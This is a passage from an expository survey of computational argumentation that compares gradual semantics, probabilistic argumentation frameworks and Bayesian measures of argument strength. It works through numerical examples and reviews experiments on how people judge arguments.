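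Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve principles, but Alfano and colleagues object that it depends only on the difference between the total strength of a claim's supporters and that of its attackers. If every base score is 1, a claim with two attackers and no supporters gets 0.2, and so do claims with seven attackers and five supporters or 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters. They propose multiplying the difference by its absolute value and dividing by the total strength on both sides before applying the same formula. The claim with seven attackers and five supporters then gets 0.9.

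Whether 0.9 is an improvement depends on what the arguments represent. If they are independent pieces of evidence of equal weight, the result under Bayes' rule also depends only on the surplus of two attackers, as it does with quadratic energy. If they are submissions to a public consultation, an almost even split seems a poor reason to reject the proposal. None of the twelve principles can be used to decide between these cases.

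It seems reasonable that an argument should be stronger if it has fewer attackers, and also if its attackers are weaker. But these two principles give opposite rankings when one argument has a single strong attacker and another has two weak ones. In *Parameterised Gradual Semantics Dealing with Varied Degrees of Compensation*, Doder, Amgoud and Vesic let the user set how weak an attack must be to count as weak, and how many weak attacks make up for a strong one. The h-categoriser fixes this trade-off, so that two attackers of strength 0.5 weaken an argument as much as one of strength 1. That is sensible if the attackers are independent witnesses, but not if they are two people repeating the same rumour.

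Another conflict concerns *void precedence*, the principle that an argument with no attackers is stronger than any argument with attackers, even if all of those attackers have been countered. Good speakers often raise an objection in order to refute it before the audience thinks of it, a technique called *procatalepsis*. If this makes an argument more convincing, an attacked and defended argument must sometimes be stronger than an unattacked one. Elise Bonzon and colleagues proved that no semantics can satisfy both requirements.

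Scores are also hard to divide among the arguments that produced them. In *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2026) measure an argument's contribution by removing it and recomputing the score. Under quadratic energy, they find a graph in which two arguments each weaken the claim by this measure but together strengthen it. An explanation that lists each argument's contribution separately would therefore mislead the reader about the pair's combined effect.

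### Scores that never settle

If a QBAF has no cycles, we can score every argument in one pass through the graph, scoring each argument after its attackers and supporters. If it has cycles, the usual method starts every argument at its base score, then repeatedly recomputes all the scores at once. If the scores converge, their limits are the final scores.

Suppose that Jones's and Smith's weather reports attack each other and both have a base score of 1. Under DF-QuAD, both scores start at 1, drop to 0 in the next round, return to 1, and keep alternating. The reports alternate in the same way under Pollock's definition, which counts neither as justified, but DF-QuAD gives them no final scores. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds would not help, because the answer would depend on whether that number was odd or even. If the base scores are 0.8 instead, the process settles, and both reports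 get 0.44.

The example also has too many solutions, because any two scores that add up to 1 satisfy the DF-QuAD equations for two reports with base scores of 1. The solutions range from complete trust in Jones to complete trust in Smith. In *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs*, Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) note that many gradual semantics, including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, do not guarantee unique scores on graphs with cycles, and they restrict their own method to acyclic graphs. The h-categoriser has exactly one solution on every finite graph, but it ignores support.

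One remedy is to reduce the effect that attackers and supporters have. Alfano and colleagues prove that one of their semantics always converges if this effect is small enough relative to the largest number of arrows pointing at any argument. This reduces open-mindedness, because attackers and supporters then cannot move an argument far from its base score. The exponential semantics has a similar limit, since an argument with a base score of 0.5 can never fall below 0.25, however many attackers it has.

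Potyka developed another remedy, which is to change the scores continuously rather than in jumps. The scores of the two weather reports then both fall smoothly from 1 to 0.5.

Most graphs that researchers have tried do converge. Alfano and colleagues tested their semantics on 3,000 randomly weighted graphs of 100 to 3,000 arguments, and at least 95 per cent converged. Rapberger and colleagues, who score the assumptions of assumption-based argumentation directly, report convergence in 90 per cent of their artificial test cases. When they built the arguments first and scored those as a QBAF, only about 70 per cent converged. Random graphs may not resemble real disputes, though, where two parties who deny each other's claims form a cycle.

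### Do people judge arguments this way?

Advocates of gradual semantics often say that it resembles human judgment. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022), in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, tested this for principles that apply to attacks without base scores. They recruited 98 master's students at the University of Belgrade who knew no argumentation theory. After a short tutorial, each student read 16 sets of two to four arguments and rated every argument from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). Of these students, 57 also saw a graph of the attacks and 41 saw only the text.

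The researchers then checked how often the ratings followed each principle:

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: unconnected arguments don't change a ranking | 73% | 89% |
| Anonymity within a task: arguments in equivalent positions get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Anonymity between tasks: graphs of the same shape get the same ranking | 25% | 64% |
| Void precedence: unattacked arguments beat attacked ones | 47% | 73% |
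| Maximality: unattacked arguments get the top rating | 39% | 57% |

The students with graphs did better on all 44 items, and the difference was statistically significant on 27. But the researchers had drawn the graphs, so some of the improvement may come from students rating an argument by the arrows pointing at it, as the principles prescribe, instead of by its content.

Maximality did worst among the students who saw graphs, and one task shows why. Two people disagree about how many sets should decide a tennis match, a third objects to one of them, and a fourth says that young players should get more money. Nobody attacks the last two arguments, but only 12 per cent of the students without graphs and 21 per cent of those with graphs gave both the top rating. Vesic and colleagues suggest that the students drew on their own opinions, since people may doubt an argument that nobody has attacked.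 This favours base scores, which allow an unattacked argument to be weak.

A follow-up, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, added principles about reinstatement and sceptical acceptance. Graphs again helped with the original principles but not with the new ones. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles, and students who saw no graph did better if they drew one themselves.

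Two earlier experiments, which Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published in 2010, are more directly relevant to the scores. People's confidence in an argument recovered only partly when its attacker was attacked. The h-categoriser also restores A only partly in the wet-streets example, to 0.67, while Dung's semantics restore it completely. The results support graded recovery in general, but they don't favour one formula. None of these experiments compared people's ratings with the numbers that DF-QuAD or quadratic energy produces.

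### Strength in what sense?

Prakken, in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, raises a more basic objection, that proposals for gradual semantics often leave unclear what they measure. He distinguishes three kinds of strength, following Aristotle's division between logic, dialectic and rhetoric:

- *Logical strength* is how well the premises support the conclusion, either taken alone or in light of all the relevant counterarguments.
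- *Dialectical strength* is how well an argument can withstand challenge in a discussion that is still going on.
- *Rhetorical strength* is how likely the argument is to persuade an audience, which is a question for psychology.

An argument can be dialectically stronger than another but less persuasive. Suppose one argument goes from *p* to *q* in a single defeasible step, and another goes from *p* to *r* and then to *q*. The first is dialectically stronger because it gives an opponent one fewer step to attack. For the same reason, officials who fear an appeal often justify their decisions as briefly as possible. But an audience that already accepts both steps of the longer argument, and has never thought about a direct link, will find the longer one more persuasive. Void precedence is reasonable as a principle about how open an argument is to challenge, while procatalepsis is about persuasion.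 The proof that the two principles conflict is therefore a problem only for a semantics that is supposed to measure both kinds of strength.

Prakken also complains that it is often unclear what a graph's nodes represent. In some graphs each node is a statement, such as "we should buy an SUV", and the statement "SUVs are safe, and safety matters to us" supports it. In ASPIC+, these two statements would be the conclusion and premises of a single argument, and so a single node. Weighing supporters against attackers makes sense for statements, since supporters are reasons to believe a statement and attackers are reasons not to. It makes less sense when the nodes are whole arguments and the supporters are their parts, because having more parts doesn't make an argument better and gives opponents more to attack.

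Even where a supporter is a separate argument, counting supporters can mislead. Suppose one argument has a single premise, backed by one supporter, and another has two premises and two supporters, which both back the same premise. The second argument has more supporters, but one of its premises has no support. Counting attackers can also mislead. An argument with one unanswerable attacker is in a worse position than an argument with two attackers that may yet be refuted, but a common principle ranks the first argument higher.

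Sometimes the effect of support depends on the audience. John argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Mary adds that Nixon regularly attended a Quaker church. Bob replies that Nixon went only to please his wife, who is the Quaker in this example. If the audience already believed that Nixon was a Quaker, Bob's reply does not weaken John's argument, and it seems unfair to penalize John because Mary's support failed. If the audience wanted evidence that Nixon was a Quaker, the reply does weaken John's argument. A QBAF can represent this difference only through the base score given to John's argument.

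In a follow-up, *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength*, Prakken defines an argument's dialectical strength by the number of ways opponents could successfully attack it if the debate continued. Most of the published principles do not hold for this notion.

Recent work partly addresses the complaint about structure. Rago and colleagues score an argument's premises before the argument itself. Each supporter or attacker affects only the premise it concerns, and a second function combines the premises' scores. In Prakken's example, two supporters of the first premise therefore don't strengthen the second. Rago and colleagues also count arguments whose premises have no support yet, such as an unsupported doubt about carbon dioxide measurements in a debate on climate change. An earlier method for the same kind of graph ignored such arguments.

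Rapberger and colleagues do something similar for joint attacks. In the picnic example, bad weather and absent friends attack together, so the strength of the attack depends on both. If we multiply their base scores of 0.1 and 0.2, the attack has a strength of only 0.02, and the picnic remains a good idea.

Neither method specifies which kind of strength its scores measure. This problem affects DF-QuAD least in the use its designers introduced it for, decision support in engineering, where each node is a statement for or against a design option and the people making the decision supply the base scores. The problem is more serious in a debate between two speakers, where a claim's score of 0.35 might mean that the evidence is against it, that its defender has not yet answered an objection, or that listeners will probably reject it. The formula is the same in all three cases.

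## Attaching probabilities to arguments and attacks

Unlike a strength score, a probability is always the probability of something, and researchers interpret the probability of an argument in two ways. In the *constellations approach*, it is uncertain which arguments and attacks belong in the graph, and an argument's probability is the chance that it is there. In the *epistemic approach*, the graph is fixed, and an argument's probability is the degree to which someone believes it.

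### Uncertainty about the graph

Hengfei Li, Nir Oren and Timothy Norman introduced probabilistic argumentation frameworks of the constellations kind in 2011, and Hunter developed the idea further. A *subframework* consists of some of a framework's arguments and some of the attacks between them. A probability distribution gives each subframework a number, which is the chance that it is the actual dispute, and the numbers add up to 1. Then, for a chosen semantics:

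acceptance probability of *a* = sum of P(G) over every subframework G in which the semantics accepts *a*

Suppose a lawyer is defending a driver accused of speeding. The lawyer will certainly present argument *a*, that the car's satnav recorded a legal speed. With probability 0.4, the prosecution will present argument *b*, an expert's testimony that this satnav's records are unreliable. If the expert testifies, *b* defeats *a*. Otherwise *a* stands, so its acceptance probability is 0.6.

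The lawyer may also find a report showing that the expert tested a different model. This argument, *c*, attacks *b* and has a probability of 0.5. If the two uncertain arguments are independent, there are four possible graphs:

| Arguments in the graph | Probability | Does *a* stand? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Yes |
| *a*, *c* | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Yes |
| *a*, *b* | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | No |
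| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Yes, because *c* defeats *b* |

The acceptance probability of *a* is therefore 0.8.

Attacks can be uncertain too. The expert might be certain to testify, but the testimony might have only a 0.4 chance of applying to this satnav. Vesic and Doder (2024), in *Argumentation theory*, give the standard definition, in which an attack's probability is conditional on both of its arguments being in the graph.

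An argument's probability of acceptance still depends on the semantics. In an example from Hunter (2022), A and B attack each other and C attacks B. A is always present, while B and C may each be present or absent, which gives four equally likely graphs. Grounded semantics accepts A in every graph except the one with only A and B, where it accepts nothing, so A has probability 0.75. Under credulous acceptance with preferred semantics, A gets 1 and B gets 0.25, so two arguments that attack each other have probabilities that add up to more than 1. Alfano, Greco and colleagues avoid this in *Conditional Probabilistic Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) by dividing each graph's probability among its extensions. In Hunter's example, that gives A 0.875 and B 0.125.

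### What independence hides

The calculation for the driver multiplied 0.4 by 0.5, which is correct only if the expert's testimony and the report are independent. But the prosecution might call the expert only after checking that no such report exists. Then *b* and *c* never occur together, and the acceptance probability of *a* falls to 0.6. Or the expert's testimony might lead the lawyer to the report, in which case *c* always accompanies *b* and *a* always stands. Both cases fit the same two probabilities, so we can conclude only that the acceptance probability of *a* lies between 0.6 and 1.

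Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks with Marginal Probabilities*, propose reporting a range of probabilities instead of a single number when arguments are not assumed to be independent. In their example, a lawyer expects that the other side's witnesses may make two arguments, each with probability 0.6, and that a third argument, with probability 0.4, would attack both. Under independence, the chance that the two arguments appear without the third, and so can be jointly defended, is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the lawyer might not prepare for them. Without that assumption, the chance is anywhere from 0 to 0.6. It is 0.6 if the two witnesses always appear together and the third argument appears only when they don't.

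Such correlations often arise when arguments share premises. Suppose two objections to *a* each have a probability of 0.4. If they are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If both depend on the same uncertain premise and on nothing else uncertain, they are either both present or both absent, so the probability that neither is present is 0.6. Assuming independence in this second case would wrongly give 0.36, because it counts the uncertainty about the shared premise twice.

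Assuming independence can also give positive probability to graphs that make no sense. The argument that John was in London contains the argument that he was in Holland Park, so no graph should include the first without the second. Popescu and Wallner (2024), in *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach*, describe a remedy in which the user gives probabilities for the three possible cases: neither argument, only the Holland Park argument, or both. Another remedy is to assign uncertainty to premises and rules and derive the uncertainty of arguments from them, so that two arguments with a common premise are both affected by its uncertainty. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) studies a version of this idea without numerical probabilities.

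Alfano and colleagues allow conditional probabilities. In their example, a party planner gives Bob a 0.6 chance of being available and Carl 0.8, and thinks David will come with probability 0.4 if both of them do. The chance that all three are in the graph is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.192. However, each argument can have only one condition, and an argument drops out of the graph when its condition fails. David is therefore missing whenever Bob or Carl is, although the planner said nothing about those cases.

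Full generality requires a probability for every subframework. Few people could supply that many numbers, which is why independence remains popular despite its faults.

### Too many graphs to list

With 20 uncertain arguments there are about a million possible graphs, and with 40 there are about a trillion. Uncertain attacks add more.

We can sometimes calculate the probability without listing them. In the driver's case, *b* stands with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so *a* stands with probability 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. DF-QuAD does the same arithmetic if the base scores are 1, 0.4 and 0.5, so its score of 0.8 for *a* is also the probability that *a* stands.

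The shortcut fails when an argument can affect another by two routes. Suppose two experts are certain to testify against the satnav, and the report, again with probability 0.5, would discredit both. Then *a* stands exactly when the report exists, so its acceptance probability is 0.5. The shortcut gives each expert a 0.5 chance of standing and *a* only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it treats the experts as independent when both depend on the same report. In *Fast Computing of Dung Semantics in Acyclic Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, Bistarelli, David and colleagues give an exact method for graphs with at most one directed path between any two arguments, where this problem cannot arise. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the graph.

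For other graphs, Popescu and Wallner prove that exact acceptance probabilities are hard to compute even without cycles, although evaluating any one acyclic graph is easy. They also give an algorithm for the related problem of computing the probability that a given set is a complete extension. It splits the graph into small overlapping groups of arguments and combines partial results, without ever listing whole subframeworks. It solved test cases with up to 750 arguments within five minutes each when the graphs were close enough to a tree, but some runs on less tree-like graphs timed out. In four cases, ordinary decimal arithmetic rounded a tiny positive probability to 0, and exact fractions corrected this with little extra computation.

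### Sampling

Li, Oren and Norman used simulation to estimate the probability that *a* is accepted. The program draws a random graph, including each uncertain argument and attack according to its probability, then runs the semantics on the graph and records whether *a* is accepted. After many draws, the estimate is the share of graphs in which *a* is accepted.

Alfano and colleagues calculate how many draws this takes. For an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the number is

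n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up.

Estimating a probability to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 draws, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445. Neither number depends on the size of the graph, though each draw takes longer to evaluate on a larger graph. *Efficiently Estimating the Probability of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fazzinga, 2013) uses properties of the complete, grounded and preferred semantics to estimate the probability that a set is an extension from far fewer draws.

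Guaranteeing a fixed margin of error is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, an estimate of 0 is within a margin of 0.05. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, Alfano and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee an error proportional to the true value, even on acyclic graphs. They also prove, under the same assumption, that no efficient method can guarantee a fixed margin for preferred or stable semantics on every graph. Their method guarantees a fixed margin for grounded semantics on any graph, and for the other semantics on graphs with no odd cycles.

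### Degrees of belief in a fixed graph

Hunter and Thimm (2014), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, consider someone watching a debate on television. The viewer hears every argument and cannot add any, so the argument graph is fixed, but may still doubt some of the arguments. An argument is labelled in if the viewer's belief in it is above 0.5, out if it is below 0.5, and undecided if it is exactly 0.5.

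Nothing so far makes the beliefs fit the graph. Hunter and Thimm therefore define conditions that beliefs might satisfy, of which these are the main ones:

- *Coherence*: if one argument attacks another, the beliefs in the two add up to at most 1.
- *Rationality*: if the viewer believes an attacker, with a belief above 0.5, then the belief in its target is at most 0.5.
- *Foundedness*: the belief in any argument without attackers is 1.
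- *Optimism*: the belief in an argument is at least 1 minus the sum of the beliefs in its attackers.

Coherence implies rationality, and optimism implies foundedness. In the wet streets example, C (the neighbour meant a different street) attacks B (the city cleaned the streets), which attacks A (it rained). Here are five viewers:

| Belief in C | Belief in B | Belief in A | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
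| 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Coherence |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Coherence and rationality |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | Optimism |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Foundedness and optimism |

The second viewer's beliefs violate coherence twice, since 1 + 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.7 are both more than 1. The first viewer's beliefs are the only ones that satisfy both coherence and optimism, and they match the grounded extension.

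On graphs with cycles, the two conditions usually allow more than one set of beliefs. For Jones's and Smith's contradictory weather reports, they require only that the two beliefs add up to exactly 1. In the burglary graph, the beliefs in the waiter's and the inspector's stories must also add up to 1, and the belief in *c*, that the suspect has no alibi, can be no larger than 1 minus the larger of these two beliefs. So the belief in *c* is at most 0.5, and the belief in her denial is at least 0.5. Someone who believes the waiter to degree 0.9 must believe the denial to at least 0.9. Under these conditions, then, a viewer can never disbelieve the denial, which preferred semantics accepts sceptically and grounded semantics leaves undecided.

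To choose among the permitted beliefs, Hunter and Thimm use *maximum entropy*, which selects the distribution that adds the least information beyond the stated conditions. Under coherence and optimism, this distribution always matches the grounded labelling, with 1 for in, 0 for out and 0.5 for undecided. Maximum entropy can also supply beliefs that a person has not stated. If a viewer says only that she believes Jones to degree 0.8, coherence allows any belief in Smith from 0 to 0.2, and maximum entropy selects 0.2. Their later paper, *Probabilistic Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, measures how badly a person's stated beliefs conflict with the graph and shows how to reason from them despite the conflict.

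Foundedness seems too strong for real audiences, as many of the Belgrade students did not give unattacked arguments the top rating. Hunter and Thimm find rationality alone more appealing for modelling audiences. However, an audience's average beliefs can be irrational even if every member is rational. Suppose A attacks B, one viewer believes A to degree 1 and B to 0.4, and another believes A to 0.4 and B to 0.8. Both viewers are rational, but their average beliefs, 0.7 in A and 0.6 in B, are not.

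The driver's case shows why the two approaches need different numbers. The lawyer's inputs for *a*, *b* and *c* were 1, 0.4 and 0.5, the chances that each argument would come up. As beliefs, these numbers would break coherence, because *b* attacks *a* and 1 + 0.4 is more than 1. The resulting acceptance probabilities, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, satisfy coherence because no extension contains both an argument and its attacker.

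### Probabilities over labels

A belief of 0.5 in an argument could mean that the argument is certainly undecided, or that it is equally likely to be in or out. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) separates these cases by attaching probabilities to whole labellings of the graph, so that each argument has a separate probability for each label. Jones's report could then be undecided with probability 1, or in and out with probability 0.5 each.

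If we add a label, *absent*, for arguments that never come up, the same method covers uncertainty about the graph. In the driver's case, *b* is in with probability 0.2, out with probability 0.2 and absent with probability 0.6. The acceptance probability alone, 0.2, doesn't show that the expert is much more likely to stay away than to lose the argument.

### Where the numbers come from

Much of this work, including that of Alfano and colleagues, takes the probabilities as given. For the constellations approach, Fazzinga and colleagues suggest deriving them from statistics on how often an argument or attack occurs, or from the chance that the person who would raise it takes part in the dispute. If a program extracted the attacks from text, its error rate could be a third source. In the epistemic approach, the probabilities measure how strongly someone believes an argument's premises and the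 step to its conclusion. Updating a belief when new evidence arrives is a separate problem, for which Bayes' rule is needed.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. An expert who testified in 2 of 5 similar trials and one who testified in 400 of 1,000 both get a probability of 0.4. *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) replaces each probability with a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values that is wide after 5 trials and narrow after 1,000. A simpler option is to ask people for a range. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) does this for the starting weights of gradual semantics, and corrects ranges that break the properties the weights should have. In the driver example, suppose the lawyer puts the chance of the expert testifying between 0.3 and 0.5, and the chance of finding the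 report between 0.4 and 0.6. If the two are independent, the acceptance probability of *a* is between 0.7 and 0.88.

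## Measuring argument strength with Bayes' rule instead

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford measure an argument's strength without drawing a graph. They consider an argument strong if its premises should greatly change someone's belief in the conclusion, and they use Bayes' rule to calculate the change. They assign probabilities to ordinary claims, such as that it rained, rather than to arguments and attacks as in the previous section.

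### Belief before and after

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

The prior and posterior odds describe the listener's belief in a claim before and after the evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 is eight times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

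Hahn and Oaksford's *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006) distinguishes how convinced the listener ends up from how much the argument changed the listener's mind. The posterior probability of the conclusion measures the first, and the likelihood ratio is one measure of the second. Deductive validity doesn't capture this distinction. "God exists, because God exists" is valid, but it doesn't change how strongly a listener believes the conclusion, because the listener already believes the premise to exactly the same degree.

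### Arguing from a lack of evidence

Textbooks treat "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. "This drug is not toxic, because tests found no toxic effects" also argues from a lack of evidence, but it is often a good argument. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, attribute such differences in strength to the content of the arguments rather than their form.

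Suppose a test detects 70 per cent of toxic drugs and correctly clears 90 per cent of safe ones. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.1 = 7 in favour of toxicity, and a negative result has a ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3 in favour of safety. If the prior odds are even, a positive result makes toxicity 0.875 probable and a negative result makes safety 0.75 probable. The argument from ignorance, which infers safety from a negative result, is weaker here but still fairly strong. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, show that at even odds the argument from a positive result is stronger whenever the test clears safe drugs more reliably than it detects toxic ones and the two rates add up to more than 1. Many clinical tests meet these conditions.

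The prior matters too. If only 1 per cent of such drugs are toxic, a positive result raises the probability of toxicity to just 0.07, while a negative result raises the probability of safety from 0.99 to 0.997. The positive result changes the listener's belief more, but it leaves the listener much less convinced of toxicity than the negative result leaves them of safety.

The ghost argument fails on both counts. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, because nobody would have proved that ghosts don't exist even if there were none, and most people start with a low prior for ghosts.

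Some arguments of the same form as the ghost argument are good. Hahn and colleagues imagine a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". How strongly this suggests that Smith is coming depends on how many people have replied. If Smith isn't coming, the report can be true only if he hasn't replied. So if half the staff have replied, and Smith is as likely to reply as anyone else, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. If nine-tenths have replied, the ratio is 10, and if everybody has replied, Smith must be coming.

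### Do people's ratings follow the rule?

In the first experiment on this account, Oaksford and Hahn (*A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, 2004) found that people rated positive arguments as more convincing than negative ones, and that the amount of evidence and prior belief affected the ratings. Hahn and colleagues repeated the test with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University, using dialogues on four topics. In one, Adam already has an opinion about privatising public transport, and Brenda offers him further evidence. Participants rated how convinced Adam should now be, from 0 to 10.

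| What the researchers varied | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Source: for example, a research body or passers-by on television | 5.58 | 3.21 |
| Argument: positive or negative | 4.53 | 4.27 |
| Adam's prior belief: "fairly convinced" or "sort of believed" | 4.47 | 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. Two were small, though, and most theories would predict that reliable sources are more convincing.

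A second experiment, with 72 students, tested arguments like the one about ghosts. The inference that a book was on the shelf because the library catalogue did not list it as missing scored 6.16. The more ordinary negative inference, that a book was absent because the catalogue did not list it as present, scored 4.0.

Numerical predictions are a harder test of the Bayesian account, and *Rational argument, rational inference* describes two such tests. In the first, by Harris, Hsu and Madsen, participants judged arguments that a policy was bad because Hitler had adopted it, or that a film was unsuitable for children because Hitler had liked it. They then estimated what share of good policies, and what share of bad ones, Hitler had been responsible for. These estimates supplied the likelihood ratio, so the model had no free parameters. Its predictions accounted for 92 per cent of the variance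 in the ratings across five topics.

In the second, by Harris and Hahn, participants saw a city map of 100 squares on which two or three imperfect witnesses had marked where a body might be. Participants could work out how reliable the witnesses were from one map on which the witnesses agreed and the police's resulting degree of belief. They then judged maps on which the witnesses partly disagreed. Bayes' rule predicted 91 per cent of the variance in their judgements, and a model that averaged the reports did much worse.

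These fits are impressive, but the first covers only five averages, which can match a rule that few individuals follow. The second task put all the necessary probabilities on the map, which everyday arguments don't do. People may also agree about strength without following any particular rule. Pruś (2026), in *Jak krytycznie analizować argumenty?*, reports that more than 100 argumentation scholars gave very similar ratings to the same ten arguments, although they used many methods and some could not name any.

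### The same evidence, different verdicts

Suppose that the odds of rain last night were even. This morning the streets are wet, which is eight times as probable after rain as after a dry night. But the evening forecast was for a dry night, and such a forecast is half as probable before rain as before dry weather. If the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether it rained, we can multiply:

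posterior odds = 1 × 8 × 1/2 = 4

The probability of rain is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. The verdict of an argument graph depends on how we draw it.

| Method | Verdict on "it rained" |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.8 |
| The forecast attacks the claim, and nothing attacks the forecast | Rejected |
| The arguments from the streets and the forecast attack each other, under grounded semantics | Undecided |
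| The same, with the argument from the streets ranked higher | Accepted |
| DF-QuAD | 0.72 |

In a plain attack graph, one unanswered objection is enough to reject a claim, however weak the objection and however good the evidence for the claim. A preference fixes this by cancelling the weaker attack, but then the forecast has no effect on the claim, while under Bayes' rule it lowers the claim's probability from 0.89 to 0.8.

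Gradual scores come closer to the Bayesian answer. The DF-QuAD result uses a base score of 0.5 for the claim, with the strengths of the supporter (7/9) and the attacker (1/3) set so that each argument alone produces the Bayesian answer. Together they give 0.72, which differs from the Bayesian answer because DF-QuAD subtracts the attacker's strength from the supporter's, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihood ratios. A semantics that adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios would match Bayes' rule exactly, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

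### Weak reasons that add up, and reasons that overlap

Now suppose that three independent reasons each have a ratio of 2 in favour of a claim, and a single objection has a ratio of 1/4. At even prior odds, the posterior odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 2, so the claim is probably true. ASPIC+ compares the objection with each reason separately. The objection outranks each one, so it defeats all three and the claim is not accepted. DF-QuAD, with strengths set in the same way as before, gives the claim a strength of 0.55, which also favours the claim, as Bayes' rule does.

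Pollock denies that reasons add up in this way. *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* considers two people who both report rain. Two reports seem better than one, but Pollock attributes this to our background knowledge that claims confirmed by two people are usually true, which provides a separate, stronger argument. Background knowledge can also make two reports less credible than one. Bill and Stew are each reliable alone, but when they both say something surprising in each other's presence, such as that it is raining in Tucson in June, they are probably joking. Pollock therefore gives a conclusion only the strength of its best argument.

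Pollock's hardest case is a patient, Herman, whose symptoms make lactose intolerance 0.6 probable. One positive test would raise this to 0.7 and a different test would raise it to 0.75, but nobody has studied patients who test positive on both. Pollock admits that most people would find two positive results more convincing than one, yet his rule gives no more than the better test alone. If the tests are independent given Herman's true condition, Bayes' rule gives 0.82.

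A Bayesian can handle Bill and Stew too, but needs a likelihood ratio for their joint testimony, because multiplying their separate ratios would give a badly wrong answer. In an argument graph, we can add an undercutter, that the two are joking, without giving any numbers. But in either case, somebody has to notice that the two testimonies aren't independent.

How people combine reasons is less clear. *The paradox of argument strength* reports 2024 experiments that compared one strong argument, three weak ones and all four together. In one study the weak arguments added to the strong one's effect, and in another they diluted it. The researchers suggest that people average the arguments' strengths when the weak ones are noticeably weaker. Averaging fits neither Bayes' rule, under which any reason with a likelihood ratio above 1 should help, nor Pollock's rule, under which weak reasons should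 make no difference.

### What undercutting does to a likelihood ratio

Suppose that rain always wets the streets, that the city cleans them one night in eight whatever the weather, and that nothing else makes them wet. Without rain, the streets are wet with probability 1/8, which gives the ratio of 8 in the example. If we learn that the city cleaned them that night, they would be wet with or without rain. The ratio drops to 1, and the wet streets no longer provide evidence about rain.

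The Bayesian approach preserves Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater has its own likelihood ratio, which is below 1. An undercutting defeater may not bear on the conclusion by itself, but it changes the likelihood ratio of other evidence. Undercutting can also be partial, whereas in ASPIC+ an undefeated undercutter removes all of the argument's force. For example, if the neighbour's report leaves only an even chance that the city cleaned the streets, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2, so the wet streets are still weak evidence of rain.

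Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* keeps closer to Pollock's vocabulary. It defines a reason's strength as the probability of its conclusion given its premises. New circumstances defeat the reason only if they reduce this probability to 0 or contradict its premises, so the street cleaning diminishes the argument for rain but doesn't defeat it. This definition of defeat is so strict that undercutting and rebutting become the same thing when the circumstances don't contradict the premises.

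### Pollock's case against probability

Pollock objected to treating justification as a probability. Necessary truths have probability 1, so on this view everyone was completely justified in believing Fermat's Last Theorem even before Andrew Wiles proved it. Pollock held that justification has to depend on the arguments somebody has actually constructed.

Verheij replies that Fermat's Last Theorem was always justified in the normative sense, and that Wiles supplied the actual justification. That is a fair answer if probability is only a standard for judging reasoning. It doesn't help someone building a program that must reason in limited time, as Pollock was with OSCAR.

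A second objection concerns arguments with many premises. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, takes 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all are true is only 0.37, so a Bayesian could not rely on all of them together. Yet an engineer uses 100 measurements to calculate the size of a girder. Pollock concludes that a deductive argument is as strong as its weakest premise, here 0.99.

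The bridge example isn't strong evidence that risks don't accumulate. If each measurement had an independent 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, the engineer should expect one bad measurement in every hundred. Engineers can still rely on such calculations because most errors are small and they build in safety margins. Verheij accepts that we cannot always combine uncertain conclusions. If two witnesses accuse two different people of the same crime, each accusation has some support, but it doesn't follow that both people are guilty.

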